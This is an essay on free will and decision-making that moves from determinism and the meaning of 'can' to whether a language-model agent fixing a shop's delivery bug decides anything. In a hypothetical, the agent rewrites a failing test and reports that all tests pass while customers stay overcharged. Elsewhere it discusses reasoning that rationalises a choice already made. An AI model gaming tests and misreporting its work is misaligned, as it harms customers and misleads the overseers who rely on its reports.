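His reply also does not address Rule Beta. The diner's thoughts may have to cause her order in a lawful way for her to control it, but it doesn't follow that she has a choice about those thoughts. However, he has an answer to the comparison with a falling stone. Her deliberation was part of the physics that fixed her order, so the fact that physics fixed it is no reason to think her deliberation had nothing to do with it.

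### One state of mind, several states of the brain

*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2014) argues that the diner could have ordered the meat. It distinguishes what is possible for the particles in her body from what is possible for her as an agent. When we describe her as an agent, we mention what she believes, what she wants and what is on the menu, but not the position of every particle, so many arrangements of particles fit the same description.

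Suppose that two physical arrangements, p1 and p2, are both consistent with the diner reading the menu. Because her world is deterministic, each leads to only one later arrangement.

| Particles at 19:00 | Particles at 19:05 | Diner at 19:00 | Diner at 19:05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | q1 | likes both dishes, undecided | orders the fish |
| p2 | q2 | likes both dishes, undecided | orders the meat |

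The diner is in the same state at 19:00 in both rows, but her orders differ. List concludes that both orders were possible for her, even though the state of her particles allowed only one.

He finds support in the linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory that "can" always means "can, in view of something". We can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of our bank balance. When people say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, they mean that he could have in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the full physical history of the world.

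List also argues from science. Decision theory, which economists and psychologists use to explain behaviour, describes people as having several options. Adding or removing an option can change what the theory predicts, even when nobody takes that option. List thinks that if our best theories of behaviour rely on such options, we should believe the options are real, just as we believe electrons are. He accepts that a deterministic psychology would undermine his view.

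Cyr and Gilley object that the diner was in arrangement p1. Arrangement p2 would have led to her choosing the meat, but she was not in it, so it gave her no alternative. They imagine a video game in which two states of the code look the same on the screen but lead to different events. A player may feel that both events are possible. If she learns which state the code is in, she will realise that only one of them was ever possible. Cyr and Gilley conclude that List, like a traditional compatibilist, has to give up the fixity of the past or the laws, but does not say so or explain why we should give up either.

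Other philosophers doubt that distinguishing levels makes determinism compatible with the ability to do otherwise. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a probabilistic model to argue that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise even at the higher level List describes. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, thinks philosophers underrate the defence of compatibilism based on the different meanings of "can", but calls List's version "questionable".

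It is also hard to use List's account to distinguish diners from coins, because almost anything has an open future if we describe it vaguely enough. If we describe a coin only as spinning, it may land heads or tails, even though its exact speed and position determine which. List would say that the relevant description has to come from a theory of agents. But then the diner differs from the coin because the theory attributes beliefs and preferences to her, not because her future is open.

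Samuel's checkers program raises the opposite problem. If we know the position and the program's weights, we can work out its move, so even a description of it as an agent may leave it only one possible move. By List's test, the program apparently could not have done otherwise. It could have if Samuel had added a little randomness, but that seems a poor reason to call it a better decision-maker. List considers a related objection, that if several actions fit the diner's state equally well, the one she takes seems to be a matter of chance. He can reply that people usually do what they prefer, and that an action can be unlikely without being impossible.

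### Cutting a wire

McCarthy had worked on the meaning of "can" more than thirty years before his theory of greedy John. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) treated free will as a design problem. They wanted a program that would decide what to do by considering the results of the actions it could take. Such a program has to treat several actions as possible without denying that it is a deterministic machine.

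In "Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence", John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes represent the world as a system of connected automata that send one another signals. To find out what one automaton can do, we disconnect its outputs and send signals in its place. The automaton can bring about a result if some series of these signals would do so, regardless of which signals it would actually have sent.

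One of their examples has three parts, but two are enough to show the method. Both parts start in state 0. Part 1's state goes up by 1 at each step, and it sends the signal 2 in state 0 and the signal 1 in every later state. Part 2 adds each signal it receives to its state. The last column shows what happens if we cut the wire and send Part 2 a 1 at every step.

| Step | State of Part 1 | Signal it sends | State of Part 2 | State of Part 2 with the wire cut |
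|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Part 2 will never be in state 1 if we leave the system alone, because it jumps from 0 to 2. But under this definition, Part 1 can put it in state 1, because sending a 1 at the start would do so. If the only signals are 1 and 2, Part 1 still cannot bring Part 2 back to 0, because both signals raise its state.

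We can treat the diner as Part 1 and the restaurant as Part 2. If her signal were changed from "fish" to "meat", the kitchen would send out the meat, so she can get meat. She cannot get lobster, because the kitchen has none and no signal from her would change that.

What a person can do depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at her joints and choose their movements ourselves, she can jump over a building, because some sequence of movements would take her over it. If we cut where nerve signals enter the muscles, she cannot, because her muscles are too weak. But she can ride a unicycle even if she never learned how, since the right nerve signals would keep her upright. McCarthy and Hayes then imagine cutting further in, between an "organ of will" and the rest of the brain, which holds all her knowledge. With that cut, she cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because she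 does not know it.

If we keep narrowing the meaning of "can" like this, we reach a sense in which people can do only what they actually do. McCarthy and Hayes call this sense superfluous, because "does" would serve just as well. They think the other senses are all useful and none is the single correct one. Van Inwagen could reply that the narrowest sense is superfluous only if determinism is true. If determinism is false, several actions might be possible even with everything else held fixed, and this may be what people want from free will.

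The definition also faces the choice that Cyr and Gilley describe. The imagined signal "meat" does not follow from the diner's actual past and the actual laws. We keep her past the same and let the laws fail at the cut, which is close to rejecting step 6.

Another worry is that the definition applies to rocks. Suppose a rock lies at the top of a slope above a shed. Its outputs are its movements, and if we replaced lying still with rolling to the left, it would flatten the shed. So, by the definition, the rock can flatten the shed. McCarthy and Hayes admit that their definition makes what a person can do depend more on her position than on her characteristics, which they find somewhat counter-intuitive. Their remedy is to replace the signals between parts inside the system instead of its outward movements. This helps with the rock, because no part inside it sends the rest a signal to roll,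 but the thermostat remains a problem. If we cut the wire between its switch and the boiler and replace the signal, the thermostat can heat the room to 30 degrees.

Accepting these results does little harm, because McCarthy and Hayes offer the definition as a first approximation to the idea of "can" that a machine should use when it decides what to do, not as an account of what deciding is. The diner compares the meat she could order with the fish, and this comparison produces her order, whereas the possibility of rolling left plays no part in what the rock does.

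McCarthy and Hayes also consider whether we can divide the world into parts however we like. They imagine a Martian who looks at the people in a meeting and treats all their heads as one part and all their bodies as another. A second Martian could object that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads, and will still do so after the meeting ends. McCarthy and Hayes argue that very few systems can be split into parts with only simple signals between them, so when we find such a split, there is unlikely to be another that works as well. They conclude that our ordinary division of the world into people and things is objectively better than the first Martian's.

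### Not knowing what one will choose

Until the diner decides, both dishes seem open to her. Lloyd thinks she would feel this way even in a deterministic world, because a decider cannot in general work out its decision before making it.

One of his proofs is about deciders that answer yes-or-no questions within a time limit, where silence counts as no. Suppose we number all the deciders and all the questions, and the table of answers begins like this.

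| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | no | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | yes |

Now suppose some method could predict any decider's answer within the same time limit. We could then use it to build a contrary decider, which would predict Decider 1's answer to question 1 and give the opposite, do the same with Decider 2 on question 2, and so on. Its answers would begin no, yes, no. The contrary decider works within the time limit, so it should be somewhere in the full table. But it cannot be Decider 1, because the two disagree about question 1, or Decider 2, because they disagree about question 2, and the same problem arises on every row. So no such method exists, and any general method of predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves.

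Lloyd proves a similar result for deciders that try to predict themselves, and concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself. If there is no time limit, Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no general method can tell whether a decider will ever reach a decision.

These results rule out a method that always predicts decisions correctly, but many individual decisions are easy to predict. Lloyd describes how he used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chiles rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

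He turns his results into a "Turing test" of four questions that a decider asks itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a kind of reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least in part?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anything that honestly answers yes, yes, yes and no is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself. Lloyd says that a simple machine could cheat by always printing these answers, but this does not worry him because he designed the test to help deciders examine their own sense of freedom. Passing the test does not show that a decider could have done otherwise.

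Unpredictability alone doesn't distinguish people from the weather. Tomasik (2014) points out that weather patterns are very complex, yet nobody says they have free will. A storm is hard to forecast, but it has no model of itself or set of options. Tomasik suggests that we treat people differently from rocks because people respond to incentives, including praise and blame.

Tomasik's example is Willy, an imaginary robot that can greet an experimenter, feed a bunny or break a cookie jar. Willy scores each action using weights that change from day to day, then takes the highest-scoring one. On the first day greeting scores 0.95, feeding 0.6 and breaking the jar 0.45, so Willy greets the experimenter. On the second day its weights favour loud noises, so it breaks the jar. The experimenter scolds it, but Willy has no weight for scolding and breaks another jar on the fourth day.

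She then adds a penalty of 10 to 15 points for each scolding that Willy expects, and it stops breaking jars. On the fiftieth day she leaves for a conference. Willy expects only 0.01 scoldings, so the score for breaking the jar is

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 − 12 × 0.01 = 1.11.

This is the highest score, so Willy breaks the jar. If she had been there and certain to scold it once, the same action would have scored about −10.8.

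This gives us a practical reason to scold Willy but not a storm, whether or not determinism is true. But responding to incentives is different from deciding. On the second day, when scolding did not yet affect it, Willy compared its options in the same way as on the fiftieth. A person who does not care what anyone thinks still makes decisions.

### From electrons to people

Murphy does not think there is a boundary. In Do the Math, he describes Newton's cradle, a desk toy with a row of hanging steel balls. If we pull back three of its five balls and let go, three swing out on the other side. The conservation of energy and momentum determines how the balls move, although the toy appears to count.

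Murphy treats spores as a borderline case. A spore can stay dormant for hundreds of millions of years with no internal processes. Murphy imagines a nutrient molecule reviving it by fitting a receptor on its surface, like a key in a lock. He thinks every decision is mechanical in this way, though animals add many layers of complication. If we call what an ant does a decision, he sees no reason not to say the same of an electron, and he thinks neither is free to do otherwise.

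Much of this is right. The same laws of physics apply to electrons, people and everything in between. If deciding required something outside physics, it would have to appear somewhere in that range, and nobody has found where. There was also probably no first animal that made a decision.

But systems on the same continuous scale can still work very differently. A child who counts three balls can use the same method to count apples. Newton's cradle gives the right number only because of how steel balls collide, and it has no state that represents four balls swinging out instead of three. If we say the cradle decides too, we need another word for what the diner does when choosing from the menu.

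Murphy's remarks are consistent with this distinction. In reply to a reader, he agrees that people make choices, which he calls "contextual, constrained, and 100% generated by physics". He adds that if he murdered someone and blamed his atoms, he would expect the judge and jury to say that their own atoms demanded a death penalty.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that we make decisions but do not have free will. In her view, we lack free will if the past determines our actions, and also if they are random, because nothing can influence a random event. A mixture of the two does not give us free will either. But a brain still evaluates information and produces a result, which is what she takes making a decision to be. Even if the result is determined, the brain has to go through the process to reach it.

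Hossenfelder and Dietrich therefore describe much the same process, but of the two, only Hossenfelder calls it deciding. The table shows how they and others would describe a diner in a deterministic world considering whether to order fish or meat.

| | Does she decide? | Does she have free will? |
|---|---|---|
| Dietrich | No, there is no separate act of will | No |
| Hossenfelder | Yes, her brain evaluates the options | No, the past determines the result |
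| Murphy | Yes, but in a sense so does an electron | No, nothing is free to do otherwise |
| Tomasik | Yes | Yes, and a robot can have some too |
| List | Yes | Yes, if both orders were possible for her as an agent |

None of these views gives us a reason to expect her to order something else. They all allow that physical processes in her brain lead her to order the fish, and that weighing the two dishes is one of those processes. Much of the disagreement is about which parts of this to call "deciding" and "free will".

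Some of the disagreement is about facts, however. Dietrich could be wrong that acting follows automatically from evaluating, and psychologists might find that explaining what people do requires a separate will. List's view depends on whether psychology is deterministic. How often people compare options before they act is also a factual question, since many of the choices they call decisions may be habits.

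The consequence argument raises the question of whether it is fair to blame someone who could not have acted differently given the past and the laws of nature. Two people could agree about everything that happened in the diner's brain, and about what each of them means by "can", and still answer this question differently because they disagree about what blame requires.

Whether the analogy's third claim holds therefore depends on what a person wants from a decision. If the diner wants her thinking to make a difference to what she eats, computing is enough, because she would have ordered something else if she had hated fish. If she wants it to be possible that she orders the meat with every particle in the same place and the same laws in force, determinism rules this out. It also rules out a different move by the chess program or a different path for the moon under the same conditions, so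 whether a system computes makes no difference here.

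## A language-model agent carrying out a task

Suppose an online shop charges £5 for delivery but delivers orders of £50 or more free. Because of a software fault, it still charges customers who spend exactly £50 for delivery. A programmer gives a language-model agent the software and twelve tests, one of which fails, and tells it to make that test pass. The agent can correct the delivery rule or rewrite the test to accept the wrong charge.

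The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs it. They work as follows:

1. The program puts together a text with the instruction, a list of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns these into numbers and calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
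3. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This continues until the new tokens form a complete request, such as "run the tests".
4. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there, until it produces a final message instead of a request.

A successful repair might take four rounds.

| Round | Request | Result |
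|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Eleven pass; the £50 order fails |
| 2 | Open the delivery rule | Delivery is free if the total is more than 50 |
| 3 | Change "more than 50" to "50 or more" | File saved |
| 4 | Run the tests | All twelve pass |

Training fixed the model's internal settings before the run began, and only the text changes during the run. The model can take the failed £50 order into account in round 3 only because the result of round 1 is still in the text.

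### Picking the next word

Suppose that after round 2 the model has produced "I will change the", and only three words have a real chance of coming next. The probabilities are invented.

| Next word | Probability | Likeliest word, 100 runs | Sampling, 100 runs | Sampling at temperature 0.5, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule | 0.6 | 100 | about 60 | about 78 |
| test | 0.3 | 0 | about 30 | about 20 |
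| price | 0.1 | 0 | about 10 | about 2 |

If the program always picks the most likely word, the agent changes the rule every time. If the program samples, it draws a word at random, as in a lottery where "rule" has 60 tickets, "test" has 30 and "price" has 10. A setting called temperature controls how even the draw is. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides each by their sum, 0.46.

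A single draw can affect the rest of the run. If the word is "test", the text now contains a plan to change the test, and the tokens that follow will probably make that change. All twelve tests then pass, but customers who spend £50 still pay for delivery.

Whether the model picks the likeliest word or samples doesn't settle whether the agent decides. Picking the likeliest word is deterministic, but so are both the tic-tac-toe program that compares moves and the one that looks them up in a table. Sampling adds chance, but a diner may also toss a coin after narrowing a long menu down to two dishes. The answer depends on how the model arrived at the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The same numbers could come from comparing what each change would do to the shop's customers, or from having learned that similar sentences usually continue with "rule".

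### A token, a plan or the whole loop

Drawing the word "rule" selects a course of action, so it is a decision in Moor's narrow sense. Drawing most other tokens does not, because it makes no difference to the file whether the model produces "change" or "alter". The draw itself does not compare options, so if the agent compared them, it did so earlier, inside the model or in the text.

A decision is more likely to be found in the written plan. Suppose the model first writes that changing the rule would make delivery free on a £50 order, that changing the test would leave customers paying, and that the shop wants the first result. The text now contains two actions, their consequences and a preference, which is everything McCarthy's two formulas require. The plan can also affect what the model does next, because the model calculates each new token from the text so far. However, the model may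 have been bound to change the rule anyway, in which case the plan only justifies an earlier choice.

The loop lets the agent find out what an action actually leads to, which a plan alone cannot do. If the change in round 3 had broken two other tests, round 4 would have shown this, and the agent could have undone the change. An agent could also compare two repairs by trying both, without the model predicting the results. It can also adapt in a way that the ordinary thermostat could not when a cooler replaced its heater. If a command does the opposite of what was described, the text will show this and the agent can use another command.

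*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) likewise attributes free will to an entire AI system and not to the computer it runs on, just as we attribute it to a person and not to her brain. Decisions also seem to belong to the whole system rather than to any one token, just as the diner chose the fish, not one of the diner's neurons. But the loop as a whole compares options only if the comparison happens somewhere in it, so we still need to know what the model and its written reasoning contribute.

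### Rhymes planned in advance

A language model produces one token at a time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used rhyming poems to test whether a model represents anything beyond the next token. Its researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers built a more readable substitute for part of the model, with components called features that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

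The researchers then altered these features in the original model to see what would change. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports two of the results.

| Feature suppressed | Last word of the second line |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit |
| "Rabbit" | habit |
| Words that rhyme with "it" | jaguar |

In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green". This affected the last word only if they did it at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them led to wording that suited "habit" instead. When the researchers added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the corresponding word 70% of the time.

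The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some of the plans. They say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they try.

The model therefore represented two possible endings before writing either, and these representations helped determine what it wrote. It is less clear whether the model compared the endings. The two features may simply compete, with the stronger one determining the ending, and the experiments did not test whether the model judges how good a line each word would make.

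### Planning in smaller models

Other researchers have set a stricter standard for planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between information about future output that an observer can read in a model's internal numbers and information that causes that output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also requires a causal effect, and divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for the later one.

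Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to produce "an" before the word that requires it. The two smallest models always produced "a", while the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time. When the researchers switched off features for words like "accountant", models that had succeeded did worse on "an". Models that had failed did much better when these features were made five times stronger.

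Rhyming was harder for the models. The researchers collected 985 opening lines on 43 topics and had each model complete the couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. The researchers then replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with those for a different sound, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is forward planning, but there was little sign of backward planning, because the words the model wrote after the change made it no more likely to reach the new rhyme than the words it had written before the change. In a few couplets, the model had features that prepared for a short phrase, such as "in the night".

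Planning improved with size, and even the largest of these models is far smaller than the leading ones, so a failure here is weak evidence of what a leading model can do. But it shows that a model can produce a good rhyme without choosing the preceding words to lead up to it.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, used a probe to look for paths that a model had not taken in small worlds defined by rules. A probe is a simple program that learns to predict something from a model's internal numbers. It got 2% of 293 test pairs right, while a method that used only the text and the model's choice got 19.5%.

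A probe may also succeed only because it can tell which option the model chose and work out the unchosen one by elimination. Sion therefore designed pairs of worlds in which the model chooses A both times, but the path through B continues in one world and the path through C continues in the other. On these pairs, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion does not conclude that the model lacked this information, because a probe can miss information that is there. So we do not know whether a model that picks "rule" also represents what would have happened if it had picked "test".

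### Whether the written reasoning does the work

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning produces the answer, we can watch the agent compare its options. But a model's description of its own process can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, one part of the model estimated that the sum was about 92, while another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

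Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a choice every agent faces, whether to use a tool. They trained probes on two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of questions. The probes could predict whether the models would use a tool before the models wrote any reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and question set, and above 0.95 in three. A probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

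To test whether this early signal affected the choice, the researchers calculated the average difference between the model's internal state when it went on to use a tool and when it did not. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of the change. Adding a signal from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

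In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool could set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. With the added signal, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. For one set of questions, two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed when Qwen3-4B switched to using a tool. They agreed on their classification of 58 cases. In 53 of these, the new reasoning relied on invented facts, settings or user wishes.

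These results show that written reasoning can justify a choice it didn't produce. They don't show that it usually does, since the researchers forced the change from outside. A choice can also be predictable before anyone has made it, as when Lloyd's wife knew what he would order while he was still studying the menu. And if the early and late readings match four times out of five, the reasoning may have changed the outcome in the other cases.

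*Why2Speak* (2026) gives an example of reasoning that seems to matter, in a model trained to reason about whether to intervene. Through most of the reasoning, a probe predicted the model's choice hardly better than a method that used only the text, but the probe's score rose sharply to 0.976 at the end. By contrast, a model that answered directly had already settled on its choice at the start, where the probe scored 0.997. So whether a model decides before or after reasoning can depend on how it works and what its training rewarded.

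How early a model's answer can be read from its internal activity also depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly required recall, probes could read the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On hard science questions with several steps, the models seemed to reason their way to the answer. Stopping a model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions but at most 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. The models changed their minds in writing almost only in answers where the probe also found a large internal shift.

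The conclusions of all these studies depend on what their probes detect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) points out that just before a model writes a name, its internal numbers must contain the information needed to produce it. If our agent is about to write "I could change the test, but that would hide the fault", a probe may detect "test" even though the agent is about to reject that option.

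Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B problems with several candidate answers and examined the moment before it first named a wrong one. A probe of the model's internal numbers correctly predicted which candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time. A probe for the final answer, using the same numbers, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. This second probe was still at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote the final answer in its conclusion, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before. By contrast, when Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions, the final answer was much easier to predict than the next candidate. Because the model, task and probe had all changed, the researchers could not identify the reason.

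This problem is less serious for the experiments on tools, because those probes worked before the reasoning began, often hundreds of tokens before any request. The combined evidence suggests that the agent in the shop may settle on a one-character repair before it writes its plan, and that the plan probably matters more when a fault takes several steps to find.

### How hard an agent tries

An agent pursues a goal, and researchers have tried to measure how fully language models do this. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Unlike the tests for the thermostat, their measure separates how hard a system tries from how able it is:

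goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 centimetres on average, using its abilities fully would give 17, and the model averages 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

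The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three, four or five imaginary blocks. Each model worked in the same kind of loop as the agent in the shop, reasoning in text, requesting an action and receiving the result. Each measurement of a block's height was slightly wrong, so a careful model would measure every block several times. The researchers also gave each model the parts of the task separately to find out what it could do.

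Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in much the same order across tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness measure captures something stable about them. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not reach its full ability.

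These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are not a guide to current models. The measure assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. It also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model may have learned in training to finish quickly, which would lower its score even if it pursued that goal perfectly.

A low score is not evidence that a system makes no decisions, since a builder who skips a measurement to get home early has still made a decision. A high score does not show that the system compares options, because a table of stored moves could also score 1. Success can also make it hard to tell which goal a system has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong goals may look helpful because helpful behaviour serves those goals. For example, an agent whose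 goal is correct software and one whose goal is passing tests will make the same repairs until rewriting a test is easier than fixing the code.

### Agency by degrees and functional free will

Some philosophers think that asking whether a machine is an agent is too crude. Leonard Dung argues that agency has several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy and the ability to plan, and that a system can have more of one than of another. The agent in the shop plans reasonably well over four rounds but has little autonomy, since it stops when the tests pass. This approach avoids drawing an arbitrary boundary between agents and other systems, though a critic can object that we could know a system's score on every dimension and still not know whether it decided anything. Dung could reply that someone who knows the scores already has the facts, and that a yes or no would add little.

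Patrick Butlin argues that a system can meet a minimal standard for agency by learning from the results of its behaviour, and may act for reasons if it also uses a model of its surroundings to search ahead. A language model trained by trial and error learns this way during training, but its parameters stay fixed while it repairs the shop's software. Someone who considers it an agent could reply that it still learns from the test results in its text. Whether this counts as learning or only memory is a similar question to whether the adaptive memristor changed its rule or its state.

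In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) claims that agents built on language models have "functional free will", which requires a system to act on intentions, have genuine alternatives and control what it does. Martela applies these requirements to Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and to Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. According to a passage quoted by The Debrief, the "best (and only viable) way" to explain both is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

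Calling goals the "only viable" explanation goes too far. If the agent in the shop receives exactly the same text on Monday and Tuesday, but changes the rule on Monday and the test on Tuesday, the random draw, rather than its goals, explains the difference. Goals are more useful for explaining the general pattern, such as why the agent keeps opening files about delivery.

List sets almost the same three conditions but is more careful about what an explanation can show. If the best way to explain a system is to treat it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. List considers the objection that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which produces likely continuations without believing anything and may give different users inconsistent answers. He replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that accurate beliefs about the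 world help a system predict text, so training might produce them as a by-product. He cites evidence from Gurnee and Tegmark that models develop internal representations of space and time.

List counts an action as under an agent's control only if a mental state makes a difference to it. This means the agent would not have acted as it did without the state, and would have acted the same way in similar circumstances with it. The rhyme experiments come close to testing this. Suppressing the feature for "rabbit" removed the word from the end of the line, and adding the feature in other poems usually made the line end with "rabbit". A planned word is much simpler than an intention to repair software, but it is a high-level state that controls what the model does.

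List's argument that the agent has alternatives is weaker. He argues, as he did for people, that explaining an agent's choice already assumes that it had options. But an explanation can refer to options that were never open, as when we say that water ran down the left side of a roof because the right side was blocked. List would answer that explaining an agent's choice, unlike explaining the path of water, requires preferences. That answer depends on whether the model really compares the options, which the experiments have only begun to test.

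*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises List for conflating functional autonomy with moral responsibility and a stronger kind of free will. It argues that a machine without consciousness can have functional autonomy but neither of the other two. It cites a study in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious. List can accept this finding about what people mean by "free will", because he offers his definition as a practical one.

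### Role-play, borrowed goals and missing biology

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, describes conversations with language models as role-play. He gives the example of twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object has a particular one in mind, but a model may produce the same sentence without any object having been selected. We can see this by generating its final answer again, because the new answer may be a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. On this view, the agent in the shop plays the part of a careful programmer.

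This is a good reason to distrust an agent's written claim that it cares about the shop's customers, but a weaker reason to deny that the agent selects a repair. When an actor playing a chess master on stage works out the moves himself, the character is fictional, but the actor really chooses the moves. The agent likewise changes a real file. The rhyme experiments also show that a model sometimes settles on something before writing it down.

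Other sceptics accept that these systems act but deny that a mind is behind the action. List reports that the philosopher Luciano Floridi sees current AI as a new form of agency without human-like intelligence. In earlier work, Floridi and Sanders allowed that an artificial agent could have acted differently if it had chosen differently, but did not think this required free will or mental states. Everitt and colleagues mention a still more sceptical view from Farrell and others, who regard large models as cultural and social technologies. That description suits a model that only answers questions from what people have written, but it suits an agent working in a loop less well, because the agent, unlike a library, can run a test, find that its repair has failed and try another.

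Sheepdogs have the goal of herding even though breeders gave it to them, so the agent can have a goal even though the programmer supplied it. People often call such a goal borrowed, but the agent also sets smaller goals that nobody gave it, such as finding the file with the delivery rule. It seems to have no stake in the result, however, because nothing happens to it if the shop goes bankrupt.

List quotes Farnsworth's view that today's robots lack free will mainly because they are not "Kantian wholes", systems whose parts exist for and by means of the whole, as an organism's do. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that intelligence alone will not produce it. His argument counts against the agent only if deciding has to be conscious, which Moor denies. The example of the kitten warmed by its mother also showed that having something at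 stake is a poor guide to whether a system makes decisions.

### Responsibility and moral standing

Suppose the draw is "test". The agent rewrites the test and reports that everything passes, and the shop overcharges 400 customers before anyone notices. Even if the agent decided to do this, it may not be responsible, because we normally hold someone responsible only if she could understand what was wrong with the action and let that affect what she did. For example, we do not think a dog commits theft when it selects a sausage over the bread on a table.

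The agent is a harder case than the dog because it can give a good explanation of why overcharging customers is wrong. If it can also use that explanation to choose a different repair, it meets part of the condition. But much of what we do when we hold people responsible has little purpose here. If the programmer scolds the agent, the scolding affects only the rest of the run unless the surrounding program saves it for the next one. The agent also has no money to repay the customers.

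The people involved remain responsible in any case. The programmer chose to use the agent and accepted its work without reading it, and the company that trained the model may have rewarded it for passing tests by any means. People who delegate a decision are still responsible for delegating it, just as voters are still responsible for electing a bad president. *The Pragmatist Approach* lists "algorithmic responsibility evasion" among its main topics, a good name for what the company would be doing if it blamed everything on its software. Martela, by contrast, calls such systems free and concludes that developers therefore have more to answer for. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct an AI, and should know enough moral philosophy to do it well.

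Moral standing is separate from the ability to make decisions. Something has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake, so that we can wrong it and not just its owner. On one view, this depends on the capacity to feel, so if nothing in the agent feels anything, the programmer does not wrong it by stopping it after round 2, however well it was comparing repairs. A newborn baby has full moral standing although it decides very little.

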